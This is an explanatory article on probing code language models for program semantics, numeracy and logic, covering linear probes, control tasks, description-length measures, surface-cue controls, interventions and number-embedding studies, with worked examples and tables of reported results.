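# Do code language models capture program semantics? Probing for numbers and logic

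## Code models, program semantics and probes

A code language model, or code model, is a neural network trained wholly or largely on source code to predict missing pieces of program text. Programmers use code models to complete lines, write functions from descriptions and repair bugs. For most of these models, the training objective does not refer to what a program does when it runs. Researchers study whether the models still learn to represent what a running program works with, such as the size of a number or the truth of a condition. They mostly do this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a chosen property from the network's internal activations.

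### From program text to hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits and symbols from a fixed list. The list for Qwen2.5-Coder, Alibaba's family of code models, has 151,646 entries (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*). A line such as `c = a - b` becomes about five tokens.

The network then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current code models are Transformers, in which each layer has two parts. Self-attention mixes information from other positions into the vector at each position, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The vector for one token position after one layer is a **hidden state**. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers, so a program of 30 tokens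 produces 840 hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts its vectors into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Developers train the model by scoring its output and never specify what a hidden state should contain.

Code models come in two main designs. An encoder model receives the whole text at once and learns by filling gaps in it. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained the encoder *CodeBERT* by hiding 15% of the tokens in functions and their documentation and having it restore them from the text on both sides. They also replaced some tokens with plausible substitutes and trained it to mark which tokens were original. Training usually involves only text, but Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) also gave a successor, *GraphCodeBERT*, a graph of data flow, with an arrow from each variable to the variables that take their value from it, and trained the model to restore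 arrows they had hidden. For `c = a - b`, the graph has arrows from `a` and `b` to `c`, which show where the value of `c` comes from but not what the value is.

A decoder model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so it can write code one token at a time. CodeGen, from Salesforce Research, is a family of decoder models with 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters. In *CodeGen*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) trained these models in stages, first on a mostly English collection with 7.6% code, then on six programming languages, then on Python alone. Only the models from the later stages count as code models here. Qwen2.5-Coder also began as a general language model. Hui and colleagues continued its training on a mixture of 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics, and added a second task, in which the model fills a gap using the code on either side.

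The choice of which token's hidden state to examine depends on whether the model is an encoder or a decoder. In a decoder, tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the hidden state at the `7` in `a = 7` cannot reflect anything further down the program, whereas in an encoder it can reflect the whole program. Experiments on decoders therefore tend to use a late token, after the text that determines the property of interest. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), for example, uses the last token of the prompt in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general model with 36 layers, which gives one vector of 2,560 numbers per layer.

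### What a program does

Syntax is how a program is written. **Program semantics** is what it does when run. Scott and Strachey (1971), in *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, explained the distinction through numerals and numbers. A numeral is a string of symbols and a number is what the string denotes, so that 2+2 and 1+(1+(1+1)) are different expressions with the same value. For binary numerals they wrote down the function V that leads from one to the other:

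V(0) = 0, V(1) = 1, V(ν0) = 2·V(ν), V(ν1) = 2·V(ν) + 1

Here ν stands for any numeral, and ν0 for that numeral with a 0 written after it. The numeral 111 has the value 2·V(11) + 1 = 2·3 + 1 = 7. A code model receives only numerals, not the values they stand for. **Numeracy** means representing the value of numbers well enough to compare, order and combine them, which requires an equivalent of V for ordinary decimal notation.

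A short program will serve as the running example:

```
a = 7
b = 3
if a > b and b != 0:
    c = a - b
else:
    c = 0
```

Computer scientists have more than one way of saying what such a program means. Operational semantics describes the steps of its execution. Plotkin (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics*, pairs the part of the program still to run with a store σ, which assigns a number to each variable. An assignment v := e evaluates the expression e in the current store and, if the result is m, replaces σ with σ[m/v], the same store except that v now holds m. A conditional evaluates its condition in the store and continues with the first command if the result is true, or with the second if it is false. The contents of the store at one point in the execution, that is, the values of all variables at that point, are the **program state**. Applied to the example, with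 small additions for operators that Plotkin's toy language lacks, the rules give this sequence:

| What runs | Result | Program state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `a = 7` | 7 | a = 7 |
| `b = 3` | 3 | a = 7, b = 3 |
| `a > b` | true | unchanged |
| `b != 0` | true | unchanged |
| `and` | true, so the first branch runs | unchanged |
| `c = a - b` | 4 | a = 7, b = 3, c = 4 |

The line `c = 0` never runs.

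Denotational semantics ignores the execution steps and treats a program as a function from inputs to outputs. For Scott and Strachey, the meaning of a command is a function from states to states, so two commands that produce the same final state from every initial state have the same meaning, even if they are written differently. With its first two lines removed and `a` and `b` as inputs, the example is a function that maps (7, 3) to 4, (3, 7) to 0 and (7, 0) to 0. Rewriting the condition as `not (a <= b or b == 0)` changes the text and some of the steps but not the function.

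The notion an experimenter has in mind affects what they should expect to find inside a model. With inputs (3, 7), Python finds `a > b` false and never evaluates `b != 0`, because the conjunction can no longer be true. (Plotkin lists several such evaluation orders for "or"; they take different steps but give the same result as long as every part terminates.) An experimenter who expects to find the truth value of `b != 0` inside a model at that point expects more than Python computes. A model might also produce the right output without passing through anything like the intermediate states.

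To follow the example step by step, a model would have to represent two magnitudes (7 and 3), two truth values, their conjunction, the branch taken, the difference 4, and the binding of `c` to 4. The binding is listed separately because a model could compute 4 and attach it to the wrong variable. This literature uses **logic** narrowly, to mean the truth values of comparisons and Boolean expressions and the branches they select. Only the 7 and the 3 appear as numerals in the text, so a model could not copy the 4 from it. But a model that always followed the first branch of an `if` would also arrive at 4 here, so one right answer is weak evidence that the model represented the condition.

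Research on code models uses the word "semantic" more loosely. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, ran one of the first dedicated probing studies in the field. Their semantic task was to detect Java methods in which a type name had been misspelled by swapping neighbouring letters, as in `itn` for `int`. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task. Probes reached 97.2% using the hidden states of GraphCodeBERT and 86.85% using those of BERT, a model trained on English. A reader can spot a misspelling without knowing what the method computes, so such results are evidence about spelling and vocabulary more than about program semantics as defined above.

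### Probes

A **probe** is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property from a frozen model's hidden states. "Frozen" means that the probe's training changes nothing in the model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who introduced the term for networks that classify images, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Their probe is linear and has the form

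p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights with one row per possible answer, and b is a list of offsets, one per answer (it has nothing to do with the variable `b` in the example). Each row of W produces a score, a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus an offset. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1, like probabilities. Training adjusts W and b until the correct answers receive high probability. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum.

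A probe that predicts one of the ten digits from a hidden state of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B has 35,850 parameters, a tiny fraction of the model's 7 billion. With two possible answers, the formula reduces to sigmoid(w·h + b), where the sigmoid maps a weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this form. For a quantity on a scale, researchers omit the sigmoid and fit a linear regression. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this with general language models, fitting the regression on 1,000 token positions and scoring it on 4,000 others.

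A simple probe tests how easily information can be read from a layer, as well as whether it is there. Alain and Bengio point out that a layer can never add information about the input. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured, because the information became easier to extract with a weighted sum. In the program example, the text fully determines that `c` ends up as 4, so a powerful enough probe could in principle work out the answer from any hidden states that preserve the text. Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, a later and larger study, use a linear probe partly because a more complex one may learn to solve the task by itself. However, a linear probe will miss whatever the model stores in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

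*INSPECT* collects labeled code samples, runs them through the frozen model to obtain vectors, trains a linear classifier on some of the vectors, and tests it on the others. The classifier never receives the code. To probe for program semantics, the experimenter obtains the labels by executing the code. For the running example, one might generate several thousand copies with different numbers for `a` and `b`, run each copy, and log every variable, comparison and branch. One would also run each copy through the code model and use the log to label the hidden state at the end of the condition "true" or "false". One would then train a probe on most of the programs and test it on the rest. The value of `a`, the truth of `a > b` and the final value of `c` each need a separate probe.

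A probe's score can depend on how the data is balanced and split. If `a` and `b` range evenly over 0 to 99, the whole condition is true in about 49% of the programs, but `b != 0` is true in 99%, so a probe that ignores the hidden state and always answers "true" scores 99% on it. Hidden states from the same text also resemble each other, so all the states from one program should go in either the training set or the test set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* divides its data by question for this reason.

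In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) applied the procedure to a 350-million-parameter model that they had trained themselves, using CodeGen's architecture. The model writes programs that steer a robot around a grid. As it generated each token, Jin and Rinard executed that token and paired the resulting program state with the model's hidden state, averaged over the layers into one vector of 1,024 numbers. They trained probes to predict a simplified state consisting of the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. Such a simplified state is technically called an abstraction. Jin and Rinard illustrate the idea with a textbook example that replaces each integer with its sign, so the final state of the running example would become "a positive, b positive, c positive". A probe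 that recovers these signs captures some of the program's semantics but cannot distinguish 4 from 40.

### Decodable, used, general

Whether code models capture program semantics is really several questions, which need different experiments. One is whether a property is **decodable**, meaning that a specified kind of probe predicts it from the hidden states better than specified baselines, including control tasks with arbitrary labels. In the example, this would mean that a linear probe can recover the truth of `a > b`, or the 4, from hidden states of programs it was not trained on.

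A model may not use a property in producing its output, even if that property can be decoded from its hidden states. Testing whether it does requires an **intervention**, in which researchers change a hidden state during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. If the state at the end of the condition encodes "true" and the model relies on it, replacing it with the matching state from a program whose condition is false should make the model report 0 for `c` instead of 4. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* intervenes on two general models in this way. It takes hidden states from runs in which the model writes out its reasoning and inserts them into runs in which it must answer immediately. On average, 17% of the inserted states recovered the answer in LLaMA 3.1 8B, and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

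The remaining question is whether the result holds for unfamiliar programs. A model's training data may include thousands of snippets close to the example, with short names, small numbers and the usual order of branches. *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (2023) renames variables and moves conditional statements to make programs less natural, and *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) trains probes on one benchmark and applies them to hidden states from another. For numbers, the obvious test is to use values outside the range of the training examples. A probe that reads `a` correctly up to 99 but fails at 4,000 may have learned a separate pattern for each small numeral rather than a common scale. The model may instead represent 4,000 well, but in a direction that the probe's training examples gave it no basis to learn. The failure alone does not show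 which explanation is correct.

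## What a successful probe shows

Suppose a linear probe predicts the truth of `a > b` from a code model's hidden states and gets 97% of unfamiliar programs right. To conclude that the model represents the comparison, one needs roughly four premises:

1. The probe does better than it would without the hidden states.
2. The hidden states already hold the truth value, so the probe did not work it out for itself.
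3. The probe reads the truth value, and not some feature of the text that tends to go with it.
4. The model uses the truth value in producing its output.

Each premise can fail even if the ones above it hold. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's known limitations for models of natural language. One of these limitations is worse for code because a program's text usually determines what the program computes, so it is hard to rule out that the probe did the computing itself.

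### Guessing and shuffled labels

A probe's score means little unless it is compared with what guessing would score. For each task in *INSPECT*, Karmakar and Robbes used 10,000 Java methods divided equally among the labels, so guessing scores 50% with two labels and 10% with ten. They contrast this with an earlier study by Troshin and Chirkova, in which always giving the same answer scores 90% on a task about whether a variable is declared.

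A more general check is to shuffle the labels among the hidden states and train the probe again. Whatever it still scores comes from label frequencies and luck. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeats the shuffle ten times and averages the results. For numerical targets it reports the share of the shuffled probe's error that the real probe removes:

error reduction = 1 − (error on real labels / error on shuffled labels)

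If a probe for the value of `a` is off by 5 on average, and by 25 after shuffling, the error reduction is 0.8.

When programs are generated, some test programs may duplicate training programs, and the probe can get those right from memory. The running example has only 10,000 versions with `a` and `b` between 0 and 99. If a researcher draws 5,000 training programs at random, with repeats allowed, about 39% of the test programs will be exact copies of training programs. Researchers therefore have to remove duplicates before splitting the programs into training and test sets.

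### A probe that runs the program

A closed program takes no outside input, so its text determines everything it will compute, as long as it terminates and uses no randomness. A strong enough probe could therefore act as an interpreter and succeed even on the raw token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

Restricting the probe to weighted sums helps less than one might think. Take the running example and give a linear probe only the embeddings of the two numerals. For simplicity, let each numeral's embedding be a list of 100 numbers, all zero except for a 1 in that numeral's place. The probe then has one weight per numeral for `a` and another for `b`. Set the weight of numeral n to n for `a` and to −n for `b`, and the weighted sum is

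score = a − b

which gives 4 for the example and is positive exactly when `a > b`. Now change the weight for `b = 0` to −1,000, and the sign of the score gives the truth of the whole condition, `a > b and b != 0`. So 200 weights do a subtraction, a comparison and a conjunction on text that no model has processed. The final value of `c` is harder, since no weighted sum returns a − b on one branch and 0 on the other. Even so, the best linear probe of this kind would account for about 80% of the variance in `c`.

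Probing only the colon that closes the condition rules out the simplest case, in which the probe computes the truth value from the token embeddings alone. The colon's embedding is the same in every copy of the program, so a probe on it can only guess. If a probe can decode the truth value there at a later layer, the model must have moved information from earlier tokens to that position. But the model may have moved only copies of 7 and 3, in which case the probe does the subtraction.

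One way around this is to probe for a property that no weighted sum of the operands yields. If `p` and `q` are Boolean variables, `p != q` is true when exactly one of them is true, and a linear probe given only `p` and `q` can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A linear probe that classifies all four correctly from one hidden state must be relying on the network having already combined `p` and `q` in some way. For their robot programs, Jin and Rinard instead tested whether probes do as well when the commands have different meanings.

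### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put the worry in its most general form. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a property T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, before one sees R, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. Processing a sentence S can lose information about T but never add any. If the model also gives distinct sentences distinct vectors, which is a mild assumption, one can in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so the model loses nothing either:

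I(T; R) = I(T; S)

They drew this conclusion for grammar, where a sentence may not fully determine its analysis. The text of a closed program does determine T, so H(T | S) is zero and the hidden states of the whole program carry all of H(T). In the running example, the condition's truth value carries just under one bit of information. That bit is in the token embeddings, in the hidden states of every layer, and almost certainly in those of an untrained network with random weights. The claim that the hidden states contain the truth value is therefore true of practically any model and is not evidence about the effect of training.

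This view also gives no reason to prefer simple probes. A probe's error gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues advise using the best probe available. Whether the probe "learned the task itself" makes no difference to the quantity they estimate.

The usual reply, and a good one, is that researchers care about how easily the information can be extracted, because the rest of the model has to extract it too. Each later layer starts by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so it can immediately use a truth value that one weighted sum can recover. If recovering the value would require rerunning the program from its tokens, a model with two layers left could make little use of it.

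Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments support the same conclusion. They measured how much more BERT's vectors reveal about parts of speech than fastText vectors, which ignore context. The difference was negative in six of eleven languages, which should be impossible in theory. With limited data, the probes could not extract the information that the theorem guarantees is there. The paper ends by recommending that the field study how easily information can be extracted, though it offers no way to measure this.

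### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. A **control task** keeps the hidden states and the set of possible answers but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang assign each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every context, so a probe has to identify the word and memorize its label to succeed. **Selectivity** is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

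In an invented example, a probe reads the hidden state at a numeral and predicts whether the numeral is 50 or more. For the control task, the researcher flips a coin once for each numeral from 0 to 99 to set its label.

| Numeral | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | small | large |
| 7 | small | small |
| 42 | small | large |
| 58 | large | small |
| 91 | large | large |

Suppose a linear probe scores 98% on the real labels and 64% on the control labels, while a probe with a hidden layer scores 99% and 97%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 34 points for the linear probe and 2 points for the other. The second probe's 99% is weak evidence about the model because it does almost as well on meaningless labels.

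Hewitt and Liang's real figures have this shape. They probed ELMo, an English language model that is not a Transformer, for 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point and greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorize. Dropout, the most popular method of restraining such probes, did not reliably help. Linear probes are not always sufficient, though. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% at finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, against 89.0% for the nearest equivalent of a linear probe, so the simpler probe apparently missed some of the syntax. The more accurate probe's selectivity was −0.7, meaning that it did slightly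 better on the arbitrary labels than on the real ones.

Control tasks are hard to apply to relations such as `a > b`. The arbitrary label must be assigned to the pair (a, b), and a probe can memorize it only if the same pair appears in both training and test programs. If the researcher has removed repeated pairs, as the real task requires, every probe scores at chance on the control task and selectivity adds no information beyond accuracy on the real task, so the two tasks need different training and test splits.

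Control tasks also face objections of principle. Pimentel and colleagues ask why a good probe should be bad at memorizing, since part of knowing a language is memory. A control score also depends on the model as well as the probe, because a hidden state that makes the word easy to identify makes its arbitrary label easy to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a problem of this sort. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

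A further limit, more important here, is that high selectivity does not rule out a probe that relies on surface cues correlated with the target property. The control task's arbitrary labels are unrelated to both the property and those cues. If long programs in a dataset tend to have true conditions, a probe that detects only program length can score well on the real task and badly on the control, and so count as highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

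### Description length and untrained models

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction more directly. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe p, sending the label y of a hidden state h takes −log₂ p(y | h) bits, which is close to zero when the probe gives the correct label a probability near 1 and grows as that probability falls. Bob also needs the probe, so the measure must account for the probe's complexity.

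Voita and Titov measure description length in two ways. The variational code adds the bits needed to send the probe's weights to the bits needed to send the labels. The online code sends the labels in blocks, the first without a probe. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, and so on. If a rule is hard to learn, the early blocks take more bits.

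Suppose 1,000 programs each have a true or false label. Without a probe, encoding the labels takes 1,000 bits. With one model's hidden states, 100 labels are enough to train a probe that reduces the rest to 0.1 bits each, for a total of 100 + 90 = 190 bits. With another model's hidden states, the probe does no better than guessing until it has 500 labels, and then also reduces the rest to 0.1 bits each. The total is 500 + 50 = 550 bits, although both probes end up equally accurate.

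On ELMo's context-free bottom layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on arbitrary labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the arbitrary labels took 267 kilobits to send, compared with 163 for the real ones. Codelength ranked the two tasks correctly under all ten probe settings they tried, while accuracy ranked them incorrectly under eight. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still draws on the same two codes. *Pareto Probing* (2020) suggests treating accuracy and complexity as two goals to trade off, since a researcher can game either one alone.

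None of this alone rules out the possibility that the probe, rather than the model, is interpreting the program, because a probe can quickly learn to subtract `b` from `a` with a short rule of 200 weights. The codelength has to be compared with the same probe's codelengths on the token embeddings and on the hidden states of an untrained model.

Untrained models are a strong baseline because even random weights mix information from different tokens. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Description length separates trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy does. On a larger tagging dataset, Voita and Titov measured accuracies of 97.8% for ELMo's first layer and 95.7% for a version with random weights, while the online codelengths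 were 192 and 294 kilobits. When a probe tests for program semantics, only the part of its score that an untrained network cannot match is evidence that training on code taught the model anything.

### Surface cues

Even when the model has clearly computed something, the probe may be detecting a cue that only correlates with the property being tested. For example, if `a` and `b` are between 0 and 99, a probe with access only to `a` can predict "true" whenever `a` is at least 50 and be right about `a > b` 75% of the time. A score of 80% might therefore reflect little more than the value of one operand. Researchers can address this by identifying the likely cues in advance and building a control for each.

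*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* controls for position. Its probes predict whether inserting a given hidden state will recover the right answer. States from early in a chain of reasoning recover it more often than later ones, so a probe could do well partly by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps the information carried by position and removes the rest. The real probes detect something besides position, since they beat the shuffled ones in all 50 cases. The average gap in AUROC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

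For code, the best-known warning comes from a 2021 study by Karmakar and Robbes, who used BERT, trained on English, as their baseline. They probed for cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of branching points in a method. With ten classes, BERT scored 42.65%, above CodeBERT (41.40%) and the smaller code model CodeBERTa (40.80%) but below GraphCodeBERT (46.70%). BERT came first at predicting the length of a method.

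*INSPECT* extended the comparison to 15 tasks and eight code models. These are some of the results, as percentages, using each model's best layer:

| Task | Chance | BERT | Best code model | Code models below BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a keyword or operator | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 (CodeReviewer) | 0 of 8 |
| Detect two swapped neighbouring tokens | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 (CodeBERT) | 1 of 8 |
| Detect a wrong identifier | 50 | 54.6 | 71.0 (GraphCodeBERT) | 2 of 8 |
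| Detect a wrong keyword | 50 | 62.4 | 64.3 (GraphCodeBERT) | 6 of 8 |
| Maximum indentation | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 (CodeBERT) | 6 of 8 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 (CodeBERT) | 6 of 8 |

Karmakar and Robbes attribute BERT's ranking to the code models, which encode structure worse than expected, and do not think that BERT understands code. This is plausible, but it does not explain why BERT scores more than three times chance on cyclomatic complexity. A likely reason is that words such as `if`, `for` and `while` mark most branching points, so a vector that encodes which words occur in a text contains much of the information needed to predict complexity. Length may also help, but it is probably not the full explanation. Karmakar and Robbes tried to limit its influence by predicting exact classes, and they point out that PLBART, one of the code models, is among the best at predicting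 length and the worst at predicting complexity.

Either way, most of a probe score on this task can't be credited to training on code. CodeBERT scores 39.5%, which is far above chance (10%) but only slightly above BERT (34.6%). The tasks with swapped tokens and wrong identifiers are better evidence, because BERT is close to chance on them and the best code models score far higher. But none of the 15 tasks requires a model to predict a value that exists only when the program runs.

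The number of training examples a probe needs can reveal a difference between models that final accuracy understates. In the 2021 study's test on misspelled type names, a probe on GraphCodeBERT with 100 training examples did better than a probe on BERT with 10,000. Under the online code, the labels therefore have a much shorter description given GraphCodeBERT's hidden states.

The other defence against cues is to hold out more than random examples. For the keyword task, *INSPECT* might train the probe on `int`, `double`, `char` and `boolean` and test it on `float` and `short`, so that memorizing tokens does not help. For program semantics, one can hold out:

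- ranges of numbers, such as everything above 99
- program templates, for instance by training on `if` statements and testing on `while` loops, which catches probes that depend on one fixed layout
- operators, by training on `a > b` and testing on `a == b`

The last of these also bears on the interpreter worry. A probe that reads a general representation of "true" should still work on `==`, but one that subtracts copies of the operands will fail.

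### When the encoding is not linear

A linear probe can also fail on a property that the model does represent. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* that earlier work on code models made mistakes in its use of linear probes and its treatment of attention. They ran 3,000 Python programs through models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters, including CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and CodeGen.

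Each attention head assigns a weight to every pair of tokens. Earlier studies counted a pair as connected if the weight exceeded 0.3, then checked the connections against the program's syntax tree. Anand and colleagues began by examining this threshold and found that it discards more than 99.5% of the weights. Most of the remaining connections match the tree, but they cover few of its relations, and the heads that match best mainly connect each token with the next one, which is nearly always a syntactic relation anyway. A threshold of 0.05 gave the best balance between matching and coverage. With it, the attention maps covered 30–40% of syntactic relations and around 50% of data-flow relations. The missing relations were mainly between keywords or operators and identifiers. In one example, `if` attends to the related token `is` but not to the variable being tested.

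Anand and colleagues analyzed hidden states with DirectProbe, which groups them (here, pairs of them) into clusters that each contain one label, then tests whether new pairs fall into the right cluster. It does this without training a classifier. The encoding is linear if there are as many clusters as labels, and more clusters indicate that it is nonlinear. They report many more clusters than labels across all models and tasks, usually twice as many, and conclude that simple probes are inadequate for code models.

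Their tables support a weaker claim. With three labels for data flow, the last layer of the eight models gave between three and seven clusters. With five labels for the syntax-tree distance between a keyword and an identifier, four of the eight models gave exactly five clusters. An extra cluster also does not show how much accuracy a linear probe would lose, since the cluster may hold only a few unusual pairs. The result is a good reason to run a nonlinear probe alongside a linear one, with controls for both, but it does not discredit all the earlier linear results.

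Anand and colleagues go further still when they infer that the models cannot tell how to evaluate a condition, and so cannot follow which path a program takes. The distance in the tree between `if` and the variable is 2 in `if x:` and 3 in `if x == y:`. Clusters separated such distances poorly, and for GraphCodeBERT, accuracy fell from 79% at distance 2 to 49% at distance 6. But the researchers did not run programs or probe for truth values. The vector at the end of the line might well hold the truth of the condition even if the vectors for `if` and `x` do not reveal their distance in the tree. The evidence from attention has a similar gap, because information can reach a token through several layers without a direct connection.

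They acknowledge other limits, such as averaging the vectors of the tokens in a word and using only Python. They also found that the larger models encoded these relations worse than the small ones, but the largest had 3.7 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to today's much larger models.

### Use

Refining the probe cannot establish the last premise, because a probe only measures a correlation between hidden states and labels. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrates this with probes that scored about the same whether or not a model's training task required the linguistic property being probed.

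Showing that a model uses a property requires an intervention, and there are broadly three kinds. One can erase the property by removing the directions in the hidden state from which a probe can read it, push the hidden state along such a direction (from "false" towards "true", for example), or replace the hidden state with one from another run. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased properties such as part of speech from BERT's hidden states and measured the effect on its word predictions. It found that a high probing score did not mean that the model used the property.

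An intervention needs controls as much as a probe does. Removing any direction may damage the output, so the researcher should also remove random directions and compare the damage. Replacing a hidden state also carries over everything else the new state encodes. If a state from a run with a false condition makes the model output 0 for `c`, the model may have used the truth value, or it may have used copies of the operands and compared them later. A second replacement can help distinguish these cases, using a state from a run with `a = 9` and `b = 2`, where the condition is still true. The model should still output 4 if the state passes on only the truth value, but 7 if it passes on the operands or their difference.

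A negative result is harder to interpret, because the model may store the truth value at several positions. Changing it at only one of them would then have no effect, even though the model depends on the value.

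## The first direct tests of numeracy and logic

Researchers tested language models for numeracy on ordinary text before code. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019) began with a puzzling result from NAQANet, a model that answers questions about short passages, such as which field goal in a football report was the longest. It scored 49.2 out of 100 overall but 89.0 on questions that ask which of two things is larger, even though it had no component for magnitude and its training data contained only questions and answers.

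Some questions about numbers don't require numeracy. To add or subtract, NAQANet multiplies each number in the passage by 1, −1 or 0 and sums the results. To find how many years separate two Super Bowls, it can assign 1 to 2003 and −1 to 1997 based on the surrounding words, without using the size of either number. Wallace and colleagues therefore concentrated on comparisons and superlatives, which depend on size. When they multiplied the numbers in each passage by a random integer of 11 or more, NAQANet's score on superlatives fell from 67.7 to 32.0.

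### Three tasks on number embeddings

Wallace and colleagues probed embeddings to find where the numeracy came from. They use "embedding" for any vector a model assigns to a token, whether it comes from a lookup table or a later layer. They froze the embeddings and trained probes on three tasks. For list maximum, a small recurrent network reads the embeddings of five numbers and picks the position of the largest, so random guessing scores 20%. For decoding, the probe predicts a number's value from its embedding. For addition, the probe takes the embeddings of two numbers side by side and predicts the numbers' sum.

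They filled each list with numbers close to one another, because numbers drawn from across the whole range would be easy to rank. In every task, they trained the probe on a random 80% of the integers in a range and tested it on the other 20%, so the test numbers did not appear in training but came from the same range.

Word2vec and GloVe learn one vector per word from the words that occur near it, and treat each numeral as an indivisible symbol. ELMo builds its vectors from characters, and BERT from word pieces. For comparison, Wallace and colleagues included random vectors and two versions of a small character-level network, one untrained and one trained together with the probe. The errors below are root mean squared errors, which weight large mistakes heavily.

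| Embedding | List maximum, 0–99 | List maximum, 0–9,999 | Decoding error, 0–99 | Decoding error, 0–9,999 | Addition error, 0–9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 16% | 21% | 29.86 | 2,883 | 4,389 |
| Word2vec | 90% | 71% | 2.34 | 333 | 210 |
| GloVe | 90% | 72% | 2.23 | 174 | 180 |
| ELMo | 98% | 76% | 2.35 | 62 | 46 |
| BERT | 95% | 52% | 3.21 | 432 | 455 |
| Character network, untrained | 97% | 84% | 2.64 | 44 | 69 |
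| Character network, trained | 97% | 88% | 2.50 | 12 | 15 |

With random vectors, the decoding probe does about as well as always guessing the middle of the range. It does far better with word2vec and GloVe vectors. Random vectors are the right baseline for these two because neither method uses the digits inside a numeral, so any ordering among their vectors must come from training on text. This is the study's cleanest evidence that predicting words can teach a model something about magnitude.

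ELMo's better scores are weaker evidence of learned numeracy, because the untrained character network matches or beats it in most columns. The value of a numeral is a weighted sum of its digits (472 is 4·100 + 7·10 + 2), so a probe can recover it from a vector that records only which digit is in each position. Wallace and colleagues found that the way short numerals are padded matters for this reason. Padding on the left lines up the units, whereas padding on the right puts the tens digit of 11 where 110 has its hundreds digit. ELMo did better on addition with large numbers, 46 against 69, but both figures varied by about 20 between random splits.

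### Word pieces

BERT's accuracy on list maximum is 95% for numbers up to 99, 62% for numbers up to 999 and 52% for numbers up to 9,999. Wallace and colleagues suspect the cause is its vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces, which can split neighbouring numbers quite differently. In a hypothetical example, 5119 might become `51` and `19`, while 5120 becomes `512` and `0`. The first piece is then the number of hundreds in 5119 but the number of tens in 5120, and the piece alone doesn't indicate which.

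The probe on BERT predicts a numeral's value less accurately than a guess based only on the numeral's length and first digit. Guessing the middle of the numbers that fit gives an error of about 27 on the range 0–999 and 274 on 0–9,999, while the probe's errors are 29 and 432. The probe on ELMo does much better than the guess on both ranges.

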